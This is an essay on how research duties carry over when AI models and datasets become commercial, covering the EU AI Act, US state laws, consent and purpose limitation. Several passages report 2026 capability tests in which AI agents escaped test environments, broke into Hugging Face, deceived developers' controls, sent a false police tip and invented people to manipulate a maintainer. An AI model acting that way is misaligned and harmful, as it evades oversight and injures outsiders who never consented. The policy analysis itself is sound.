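Before the Act was final, Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, criticized the exemption in *The AI Act's Research Exemption: A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?*, arguing that the drafters had not recognized how modern research works, with public and private bodies sharing a project across several disciplines. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under the lightest available rules. For example, a company might leave the early stages of its work to a university that counts as doing science.

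Under the final text, a company that sells a university's model in the EU has to comply like any other seller, and a project with a commercial purpose from the start does not meet the "sole purpose" test. The remaining question is mostly when duties begin. Article 2(8) already exempts commercial projects until release, so a company that only wants to avoid duties during development has little need for a university. It may benefit more from using the partnership to qualify for the EU's copyright exception for research.

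Colonna's concern still applies to models that stay in use without reaching the market. A joint laboratory could describe a system as a research instrument for years while a company's staff relied on its results. To tell whether science was the system's only purpose, an inspector would have to know how people in the laboratory used it each day.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo sets out four ways to read Article 2's basic rules on scope so that they cover models and systems a company uses only internally, then tests these readings against the two research exemptions. He finds it plausible to treat the provisions as complementary, so that real research stays exempt but not every internal system does. This reading fits the Dublin example well, because the definition of putting into service expressly includes a company's own use. It is harder to apply to a model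 without a separate system around it, and harder still to reconcile with the preamble's allowance for internal processes.

### Gaps on both sides of the Atlantic

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, also examines American laws. It identifies three gaps: the laws' scope is unclear and may leave out internal systems; assessments happen at a single point in time and miss later changes; and companies know much more than regulators about what their systems are doing. The incidents of 2026 illustrate the third gap especially well. To check Anthropic's search of 481 million records, a regulator would have needed access to the records and some idea of what to look for, and even Anthropic had overlooked the January case for months.

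California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does address internal use. Large developers of frontier models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Most types of incident in the law's definition require death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it.

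The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but OpenAI might have had to report it if the state regarded the models' behavior toward OpenAI's own controls as deception. The false tip in Philadelphia would almost certainly not have qualified. Excluding incidents like the tip is defensible in a law about catastrophes, because an office that received a report about every unwanted web form would soon stop reading the reports. But the exclusion also means the law can miss warnings that come before a serious incident.

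New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A short deadline helps only once a developer knows about an incident, and in most of Anthropic's cases it took weeks or months to find out. Reports under both laws go to the state, so the organization whose systems a model entered could still not be told.

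### Why outsiders cannot consent

Volunteers in a study can refuse because someone asks them first, but nobody asked Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police, since the tests were not supposed to involve them. When a test unexpectedly affects outsiders, the tester does not know beforehand whose permission to seek. Anthropic could not have asked the security company whose system ran Claude's code, because it had no reason to think the company would be affected. Van de Poel left individual consent out of his conditions for new technology partly because of this difficulty in knowing whom to ask.

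Consent works when a tester chooses a target in advance. Security firms routinely attack a client's computers with written permission that limits what they may touch. OpenAI could have made such an agreement with Hugging Face. But Hugging Face could not have consented for the owners of the four accounts on other services, and it may have had only limited authority to consent for its own customers.

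Ethics review would probably have missed these people too. AISI was studying agents, not the maintainer one of them tried to manipulate. Under the narrow reading of "research subject" that excludes crowdworkers who only supply information about a model, the maintainer would not count either. The agent invented people to persuade a stranger, much as the Zurich team did on Reddit. The Zurich researchers had planned their deception and could have described it to a committee beforehand, but AISI had not planned for its agents to deceive anyone.

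There is a good case for running the tests anyway. Anthropic says it tests models before release because it does not yet know what they can do. If companies stopped testing, customers or criminals might be the first to discover a dangerous ability. Many outsiders would presumably accept a small risk in return for that protection, if someone explained the trade-off to them.

Expecting people to agree is a poor substitute for their agreement when the tester also benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic use such tests to decide what safeguards a product needs, while Hugging Face's staff had to contain an attack and work out what had happened. Delangue's generous response does not change this, and other victims may be less forgiving. AISI sells nothing, yet its test put a maintainer in a similar position, so consent can be impossible even without a commercial motive.

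Outsiders also can't withdraw from a test they haven't heard of. A company that knows about a break-in can change its passwords and warn its customers. Anthropic did not know about the break-in in the January incident for at least six months, so it could not warn the affected organization during that time.

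## Proposals for what should carry over

The capability tests affected outsiders who had not agreed to anything, so no promise made during the research stage could protect them. In the other cases, most people had agreed to something, but often not to the later use.

| Case | What people agreed to | Who reviewed the work | What made it commercial | Which duty survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's cells | An operation | Not at issue in court | A patent and a license | His doctor's duty to disclose, which did not bind the companies |
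| UK Biobank | Broad health research, including by companies | An ethics committee for the whole project, then UK Biobank's own staff and committee | Companies use the data and own the models they train | Limits on using and passing on the data, with looser limits on models |
| 23andMe | A DNA test and, for about 80 percent, research | An outside ethics committee, for the research | Sold from the start, then resold in bankruptcy | Privacy promises and the right to delete data |
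| Paige | Treatment, under the hospital's forms and privacy notice | The hospital's committee, by one account; "not applicable" for Virchow | An exclusive license, then a sale to Tempus | Almost none, because the slides had no names |
| Streams | Treatment | No ethics committee | A company built the app | Confidentiality and data protection, mainly binding the hospital |
| Foresight | Treatment; GPs shared records for Covid work only | A research charity's board | Nothing so far | The Covid-only limit, in dispute |
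| MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M | Nothing, or a photo license | No known outside body | Companies used the faces or models trained on them | Non-commercial terms that few people enforced |
| Facebook, Koko and Reddit tests | General terms, a vague note or nothing | Nobody, or a committee that could only advise | Two were tests of running services; the Reddit test stayed academic | Little beyond site rules |
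| Chatbot Arena | Site terms that allowed open publication | No known outside body | A company that sells evaluations | The terms themselves |
| ChatGPT | Terms and a warning that trainers might read chats | OpenAI | A subscription nine weeks after launch | European data protection law |
| Capability tests of 2026 | Nothing | The testers | Companies use the results to prepare products | No research duty existed |

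In most of these cases, the company that later used the material had promised nothing to the people it came from. The original duties bound a doctor, a hospital or a university. They applied to a later user only when a contract, a sale agreement or a data protection law extended them.

Whether that happened often depended on whether the data identified people. Data protection law covered the Royal Free's records because they identified patients, but HIPAA no longer protected Paige's slides when the company trained on them. Patients, volunteers and voters contributed to a product, and someone could have asked them first, while the wedding guests in MegaFace and the programmer whom AISI's agent pressed were bystanders. Some steps are also much easier to reverse than others. Arizona State University could return the Havasupai's blood, but nobody can remove one patient's data from Virchow without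 retraining it, or recall every copy of MS-Celeb-1M.

### Telling people and asking again

Most consent forms offer a single yes or no. Tiered consent lets people allow some uses and refuse others, for example by saying yes to universities and no to companies. Dynamic consent adds a way to change those answers later, usually on a website.

Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, report on 18,212 Australians in a genetic screening study that offered both broad consent and optional questions about future research. Only 23.5 percent answered the optional questions. The rest gave broad consent on another page. Of those who answered, 78.2 percent would let universities use their samples and data, but only 33.7 percent would let commercial organizations do so. When asked about notification, 57.5 percent wanted to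 be told every time their samples or data were shared.

The other 76.5 percent may not have been happy with every use, since about nine in ten of the website users who made no choices had never opened the page. In a pilot, 132 people went through the form with staff beside them, and all of them answered. They said yes to 69 percent of the questions, compared with 66 percent for everyone who answered. The pilot group was small, but the result suggests that the people who chose to answer were not unusually suspicious. Many who gave broad consent would probably have refused use by companies if they had seen the question.

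A clause about companies in an ordinary consent form is not enough. In a Canadian survey, *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare*, only 20 percent of biobank participants remembered hearing that drug companies might use their samples.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection act already requires a company that wants to train AI on customer data beyond the original consent to get fresh consent, anonymize the data or not use it. The anonymization option is much like the one that allowed Paige to use its slides in the US without new consent.

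The best evidence against asking for consent again comes from participants. Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *The research relationship*, held focus groups with 94 UK Biobank volunteers after a regulator suggested that the biobank might need further consent to use tissue stored with their medical records. The volunteers thought further consent unnecessary. They worried that the inconvenience would make others drop out. "If you ask every time, people will get bored," one said. They also saw such decisions as UK Biobank's job.

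That is a good reason not to contact half a million people about each new study. It is weaker evidence about a move from research to a product, because these volunteers were discussing the same kind of health research they had joined. They were also probably among the more committed participants, and the sessions took place before the 2026 breach. The consent model of the Italian CHRIS health study is a compromise. According to *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, it is broad about the research but very specific about who may access the data and on what terms.

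Some patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering had already declined to share their data, so tiered consent would have changed little at Paige unless the hospital had also applied their answers to slides with the names removed. Paige could probably have built a useful model without the slides of patients who declined. Asking everyone again in 2018 would have been much harder, since the archive went back decades and many of the patients must have died.

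Chatbot Arena had an easier task because its voters keep coming back. In 2025 the new company could have shown each of them a screen explaining that it planned to sell evaluations, with a setting to stop their future prompts from being shared with model developers. This would have taken little effort, though it could not have withdrawn the conversations already published under an open license.

A duty to notify the organizations that were broken into during the capability tests would have helped them, but only alongside a duty to search the test records. Asking for consent again could not have helped them.

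### Whether the new use fits the old setting

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about an illness while asking for health advice. The chatbot later uses that fact to draft an email to a colleague. The user shared the information freely, but in a setting with its own rules about where it could go.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls respect for such rules contextual integrity. Nissenbaum, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five parameters: its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the condition under which it moves. Zimmer (2018) turned the theory into steps for research ethics. A researcher identifies the setting, fills in the parameters, and compares the new practice with the established one. Here is how that might look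 for two of the cases:

| Parameter | Slide for diagnosis | Slide for Paige | Vote on the Berkeley site | Vote on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Patient, without a name | Voter | Voter |
| Sender | Treating doctor | Hospital | Voter | Voter |
| Recipient | Pathologist | A company and its later buyer | A research group, then anyone | A company, then model developers and sometimes the public |
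| Type | Tissue and medical details | Image and diagnosis | Prompt and vote | Prompt and vote |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for the patient's care | An exclusive license in return for shares | Free access in return for reusable data | Free access in return for data the company can license |

A mismatch is a warning but does not prove that a new flow is wrong, because the new flow may serve the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Paige's license changed the recipient and the condition completely. Removing the names changed the type of information, which was enough under HIPAA but is only one of five facts that count under this test. The hospital would also have had to explain why exclusive access for one company served medicine better than open access for researchers, which is close to what the journalist Steven Petrow wanted to know. Arena changed much less,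 and its weakest point is that the public no longer has the same access to the data as the company.

The privacy test is of little use for judging capability tests. Reading a stranger's database breaks almost any norm about information, but people can object to a break-in without a theory of privacy. The false tip in Philadelphia didn't reveal anyone's information.

The test's answer also depends on how the setting is described. The license is a clear breach if the setting is one patient's diagnosis, but a defender of Paige could call it academic medicine, where the license looks more ordinary because hospitals have long studied old slides and worked with companies. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) accepts that the test may give no answer for information flows that have no norm yet, which was surely true of training AI on slides in 1984.

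Critics add that the theory favors whatever people already do. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) quotes van de Poel, the Delft philosopher of social experiments, on the theory's "inherent conservatism", which can excuse a harmful technology that follows established norms. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that the theory cannot assess technologies that severely disrupt social practices. The test is still worth keeping because it shows what has changed, but somebody has to decide whether the change is acceptable.

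### A purpose that stays with the model

European purpose limitation stops applying once data are anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) want to close this gap in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to detect depression and anxiety from recordings of psychiatric patients' voices. The patients volunteered, and both the data and the model are anonymous. The hospital can then sell the model to an insurer, which could use it on applicants who phone a hotline. Applicants could refuse the analysis, but they might not get insurance if they did.

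This harms people who never gave the hospital any data. The data that volunteers gave to help psychiatry has made it possible to guess at any caller's mental health. Ordinary purpose limitation protects the people in the training data, while Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier mainly want to protect people who are not in it.

Under their proposal, a developer could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone had collected the training data. The duties would work in this order:

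1. Before training, the developer traces where the data came from and why someone collected them, even if they are now anonymous.
2. The developer assesses what else the model could do, including uses it does not intend.
3. If those include high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the developer registers the model in a public database.
4. Anyone who later obtains the model is bound by its stated purpose.

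A developer would need a regulator's permission to publish the weights of a registered model. The regulator could instead require "hosted access", which lets outsiders query the model without getting a copy.

The proposal allows profit. If the purpose of Memorial Sloan Kettering's slides was medical care, Paige could still have sold cancer detectors and Tempus could have bought Paige, but neither could have licensed Virchow to an insurer for setting premiums. The same rule would cover models trained on UK Biobank's data, for which the current guidance leaves open the possibility of such licensing.

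But the result depends on how broadly someone describes the purpose. A pathologist made each slide to diagnose one patient, and if that is the purpose, Virchow would be unlawful. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's definition refers to "the purposes for which the training data was collected", but elsewhere they accept compatible purposes, a much looser standard. They also criticize the compatibility test in current law because companies apply it to themselves.

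The strict version would block a great deal. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, observe that organizations rarely collect data explicitly to train models. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) reports the objection that developers can't list every purpose when they design a system, but still calls for them to disclose and respect their purposes. Foundation models make this problem worse. "Medical care" is a usable limit for Virchow, but a company could describe a chatbot's purpose as "general assistance", which would rule out almost nothing.

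Chatbot Arena's voters would gain little from the proposal, because the site collected their votes to compare models and told them others could reuse the data. The proposal might still stop a developer from using their prompts to build a tool that infers political views.

Registration is the useful part for capability tests. It would begin when a model is trained rather than when it is sold, so it could have applied to the prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. A database entry would not have kept that prototype out of Hugging Face, but a regulator might have learned from the entry that the prototype existed.

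### A new review when the use changes

Ethics committees in the US are not allowed to consider what society will do with a study's findings. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) surveyed 22 countries and found that only the US prohibits committees from considering effects on society, while eight countries require it and 13 permit it.

Stanford University avoids the prohibition by requiring a separate review before it releases money for certain AI grants. Applicants write a short statement of the harms their project could cause and how they will reduce them, according to Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) in *ESR*. A panel drawn from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science responds, sometimes over several rounds, and the funder makes the final decision. In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, and 58 percent of the researchers who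 responded to a survey said that it had influenced their design. By late 2024 it had reviewed more than 160, according to Stanford HAI (2024). When one team proposed an AI tool for diagnosing cancer, participants in the review worried that insurers might use it to deny claims.

This concern is justified, but the review takes place before the research starts. If the team licenses its tool to a company five years later, the process does not send the project back to the panel. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) lists the same fault in ordinary ethics committees, which "examine research too early", and notes that companies might not submit their work at all.

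*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-stage framework that comes closer to reviewing each change of use. In the first stage, researchers train a model on existing data. In the second, people examine its outputs but may not act on them. In the third, the outputs influence real decisions. Researchers state at the start what the system does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions it must not be used for. They must ask the committee to approve a modification before moving from the first stage to the second.

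For example, a committee might approve boundaries for a tool that spots struggling students. Advisors could use its scores to offer help, but not to decide on enrollment or discipline, and the scores would stay out of students' official records. A college that later used the scores for admissions would go outside those boundaries.

However, the committee's role ends when the system goes into live use outside research. Whoever governs the product then takes over "all responsibility", so a sale would not trigger another ethics review. For the first stage, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* expects training on de-identified data to generally qualify for an exemption or a quick review.

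There is little evidence that these proposals protect people. Eto and colleagues criticize an earlier set of AI questions for ethics committees because its trial measured reviewers' attitudes, not whether participants were safer. But their own evidence is that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework and that reviewers feel more confident. The Stanford figure also comes from researchers' own reports.

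To cover commercialization, an institution would have to go further than either model and treat a license or sale as a change that needs approval. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, people who did not stand to gain from the exclusive license would then have reviewed it, and they could have insisted on terms that bound Tempus. Stanford's method would not have worked on Chatbot Arena, whose early funders set no conditions, and a Berkeley committee would have had no authority over the new company.

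A reviewer of hacking tests could have asked why a model needed internet access, as AISI now does. That question would have helped less at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the tests were supposed to be closed but the environments did not contain the models well enough.

### One permit to test, another to sell

In the US, a company generally needs the FDA's permission, ethics review and participants' consent to test a new drug on people, and then a separate approval to market it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed a comparable system for software in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), with a federal agency that could require approval before a company sold the riskiest systems.

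Self-driving cars are the closer comparison for capability tests, because pedestrians don't consent to sharing the road with test vehicles. In 2023, California's rules instead required the company doing the testing to have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and to report any collision within ten days. That October, one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian who had already been hit by another vehicle. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment within weeks, but let it keep testing with safety drivers.

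A permit for dangerous capability tests could have required OpenAI and Anthropic to prove that their test environments were closed, monitor the runs live, carry insurance and meet a deadline for notifying anyone affected. Live monitoring might have prevented the long delay in telling the Philadelphia police, but a deadline alone would not have. The permit would have to cover a whole testing program, since one company may do more than 100,000 runs. It would also apply whether or not the company meant to release the model, so nobody would need to argue about whether an escaped agent had been "put into service".

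Permits would do much less for people who contribute data. The FDA reviewed how well Paige's prostate software helped pathologists, not what the patients whose slides trained it had agreed to. The FDA could make patient consent part of an approval, but that would be a new job for the agency. Requiring any permit for a website where people compare chatbots' answers would be excessive.

The main difficulty is defining what a permit allows. A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular condition, so the regulator knows which trial results to look for. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and its developer may replace it within months. A long approval process would also favor companies that can afford to wait. These objections are serious for permits to sell but matter less for permits to test, because a tester knows what it is testing for and which systems the model is supposed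 to stay inside.

### A share of the benefits

In 2000 the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international association of geneticists, recommended that companies profiting from genetic research give 1 to 3 percent of their annual net profit to health care infrastructure or humanitarian work. Some studies now decide beforehand how to handle any revenue from their research. The CHRIS study, for example, publishes its revenue-sharing policy, according to *Legal issues in governing genetic biobanks*.

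Groups do best when they bargain early. Families affected by pseudoxanthoma elasticum, a rare genetic disease, set up an organization that controlled their samples. The organization's co-founder, Sharon Terry, was named as an inventor on the gene's patent, which gave the families a say over testing that the Canavan families never had.

Each person's share is usually tiny. Paige sold for much less than it had raised and may never have had a net profit to share. If its owners had instead set aside 3 percent of the $81.25 million sale price for the 119,629 patients behind Virchow, each would have received about $20. One percent of Arena's $100 million in annualized revenue would be about 33 cents for each of the 3 million votes it had by May 2025. Paying for votes might also attract people who click at random, which would spoil the ranking.

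Sharing in kind makes more sense. Memorial Sloan Kettering could have required Paige to supply its software cheaply to hospitals that could not otherwise afford it. Arena could have promised to keep publishing 20 percent of its votes, as LMSYS once planned. The survey that Spector-Bagdady and colleagues reported suggests that most Americans prefer something like this to a personal payment.

A more basic limit of benefit sharing is that it doesn't help people who would have refused. If a patient didn't want a company to have her slides, a discount for a clinic doesn't address her objection. Benefit sharing also doesn't fit the victims of the capability tests, who did not contribute to a product. They are owed compensation for the cost of the break-ins, which is a different claim from a share of the proceeds.

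### The case against duties that never end

Every duty that carries over with data creates work, and much of it falls on research that nobody objects to. Someone has to record where each image came from, pass the conditions to each new user and check that the user follows them. A small university laboratory may decide that an old dataset is not worth the trouble. The worst result is losing the material altogether, as Texas did with its newborn blood samples.

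Lasting duties can also weaken privacy. To honor a withdrawal ten years later, a hospital has to keep a key that links each slide to a patient, and a thief could steal that key.

Repeated requests for consent can also burden participants. In an Irish survey of people with cancer, *Research opportunities in precision oncology*, 76 percent preferred to approve research on their samples once, and 24 percent wanted researchers to ask repeatedly. In *Commercialisation fears and preferred forms of governance*, an Australian study, even interviewees who favored consent for each use saw this problem, and one said it would be "a bit annoying" to get a request every week. Requesting consent across borders is harder still because EU countries have different rules on consent for reusing health data, as *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* points out.

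Perhaps the most awkward objection is that duties carried over from research could be unfair to some companies. Suppose two firms sell the same medical chatbot. One trained it on a university's published dataset and inherits every condition attached to the patients' records. The other trained it on its own customers' conversations, under terms it wrote itself, and published nothing. If duties come from the research stage, only the first firm has them. The rule would reward the firm that nobody can inspect, and universities might conclude that publishing a dataset only makes it harder to use.

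These arguments are strong against requiring individual consent for every change of use, and fairly strong against any duty that exists only because the work was once called research. They are weaker against a limit on harmful uses. A ban on using a cancer model to price insurance would not require contacting patients or keeping a key to their names, and a legislature could apply it to both chatbot firms. The fear that such duties would prevent good research is reasonable, but it is unclear how much they would prevent, because the debate over the Common Rule produced far more predictions than measurements.

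### Duties scaled to risk

If the label "research" puts duties on the wrong people, one answer is to stop using it to assign them. Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, made that argument for hospitals with Nancy Kass, Tom Beauchamp and others in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013). They thought the sharp line between research and practice protects patients badly. A harmless comparison of two standard treatments may need months of review, while a surgeon can adopt an unproven operation with none.

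Faden and colleagues' framework applies the same seven obligations to learning and to care. These include respecting patients' rights, avoiding risks and burdens that medical care does not require, and reducing health inequalities. How much oversight an activity needs, and what form of consent, then depends on how it affects patients. A hospital might review records after giving a general public notice, but would need a patient's specific consent before trying a risky new device. This is close to Michelle Meyer's view of A/B tests, but Faden and colleagues set out what the institution owes people in return.

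Applied to AI, the approach would reverse some current priorities. The capability tests would face the strictest oversight, even though they took place before any sale, because they could harm people who had no chance to refuse. Chatbot Arena would need clear terms and protection for sensitive prompts, but not an ethics committee. Paige would fall in between. Training on slides without patients' names put patients at little risk, so a prominent notice and an opt-out might have been enough, with closer review when the software began to influence diagnoses. The two chatbot firms would have the same duties because their products carry the same risks.

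The framework was built for hospitals, though, and it depends on an exchange that companies do not offer. Under its seventh obligation, patients should contribute to learning because they benefit from what the health system learned from others. This is fair if the system treats them well and uses the results for everyone. It is hard to see why a patient would owe the same to the investors in Paige, or a Reddit user to a team of persuasion researchers.

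Someone also has to estimate the risk, and in most of these cases that would be the company. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably thought their closed hacking tests were safe for outsiders. People also care about more than risk. The Havasupai suffered no physical injury from research into their ancestors' migrations, and a committee looking only for danger would probably have approved it.
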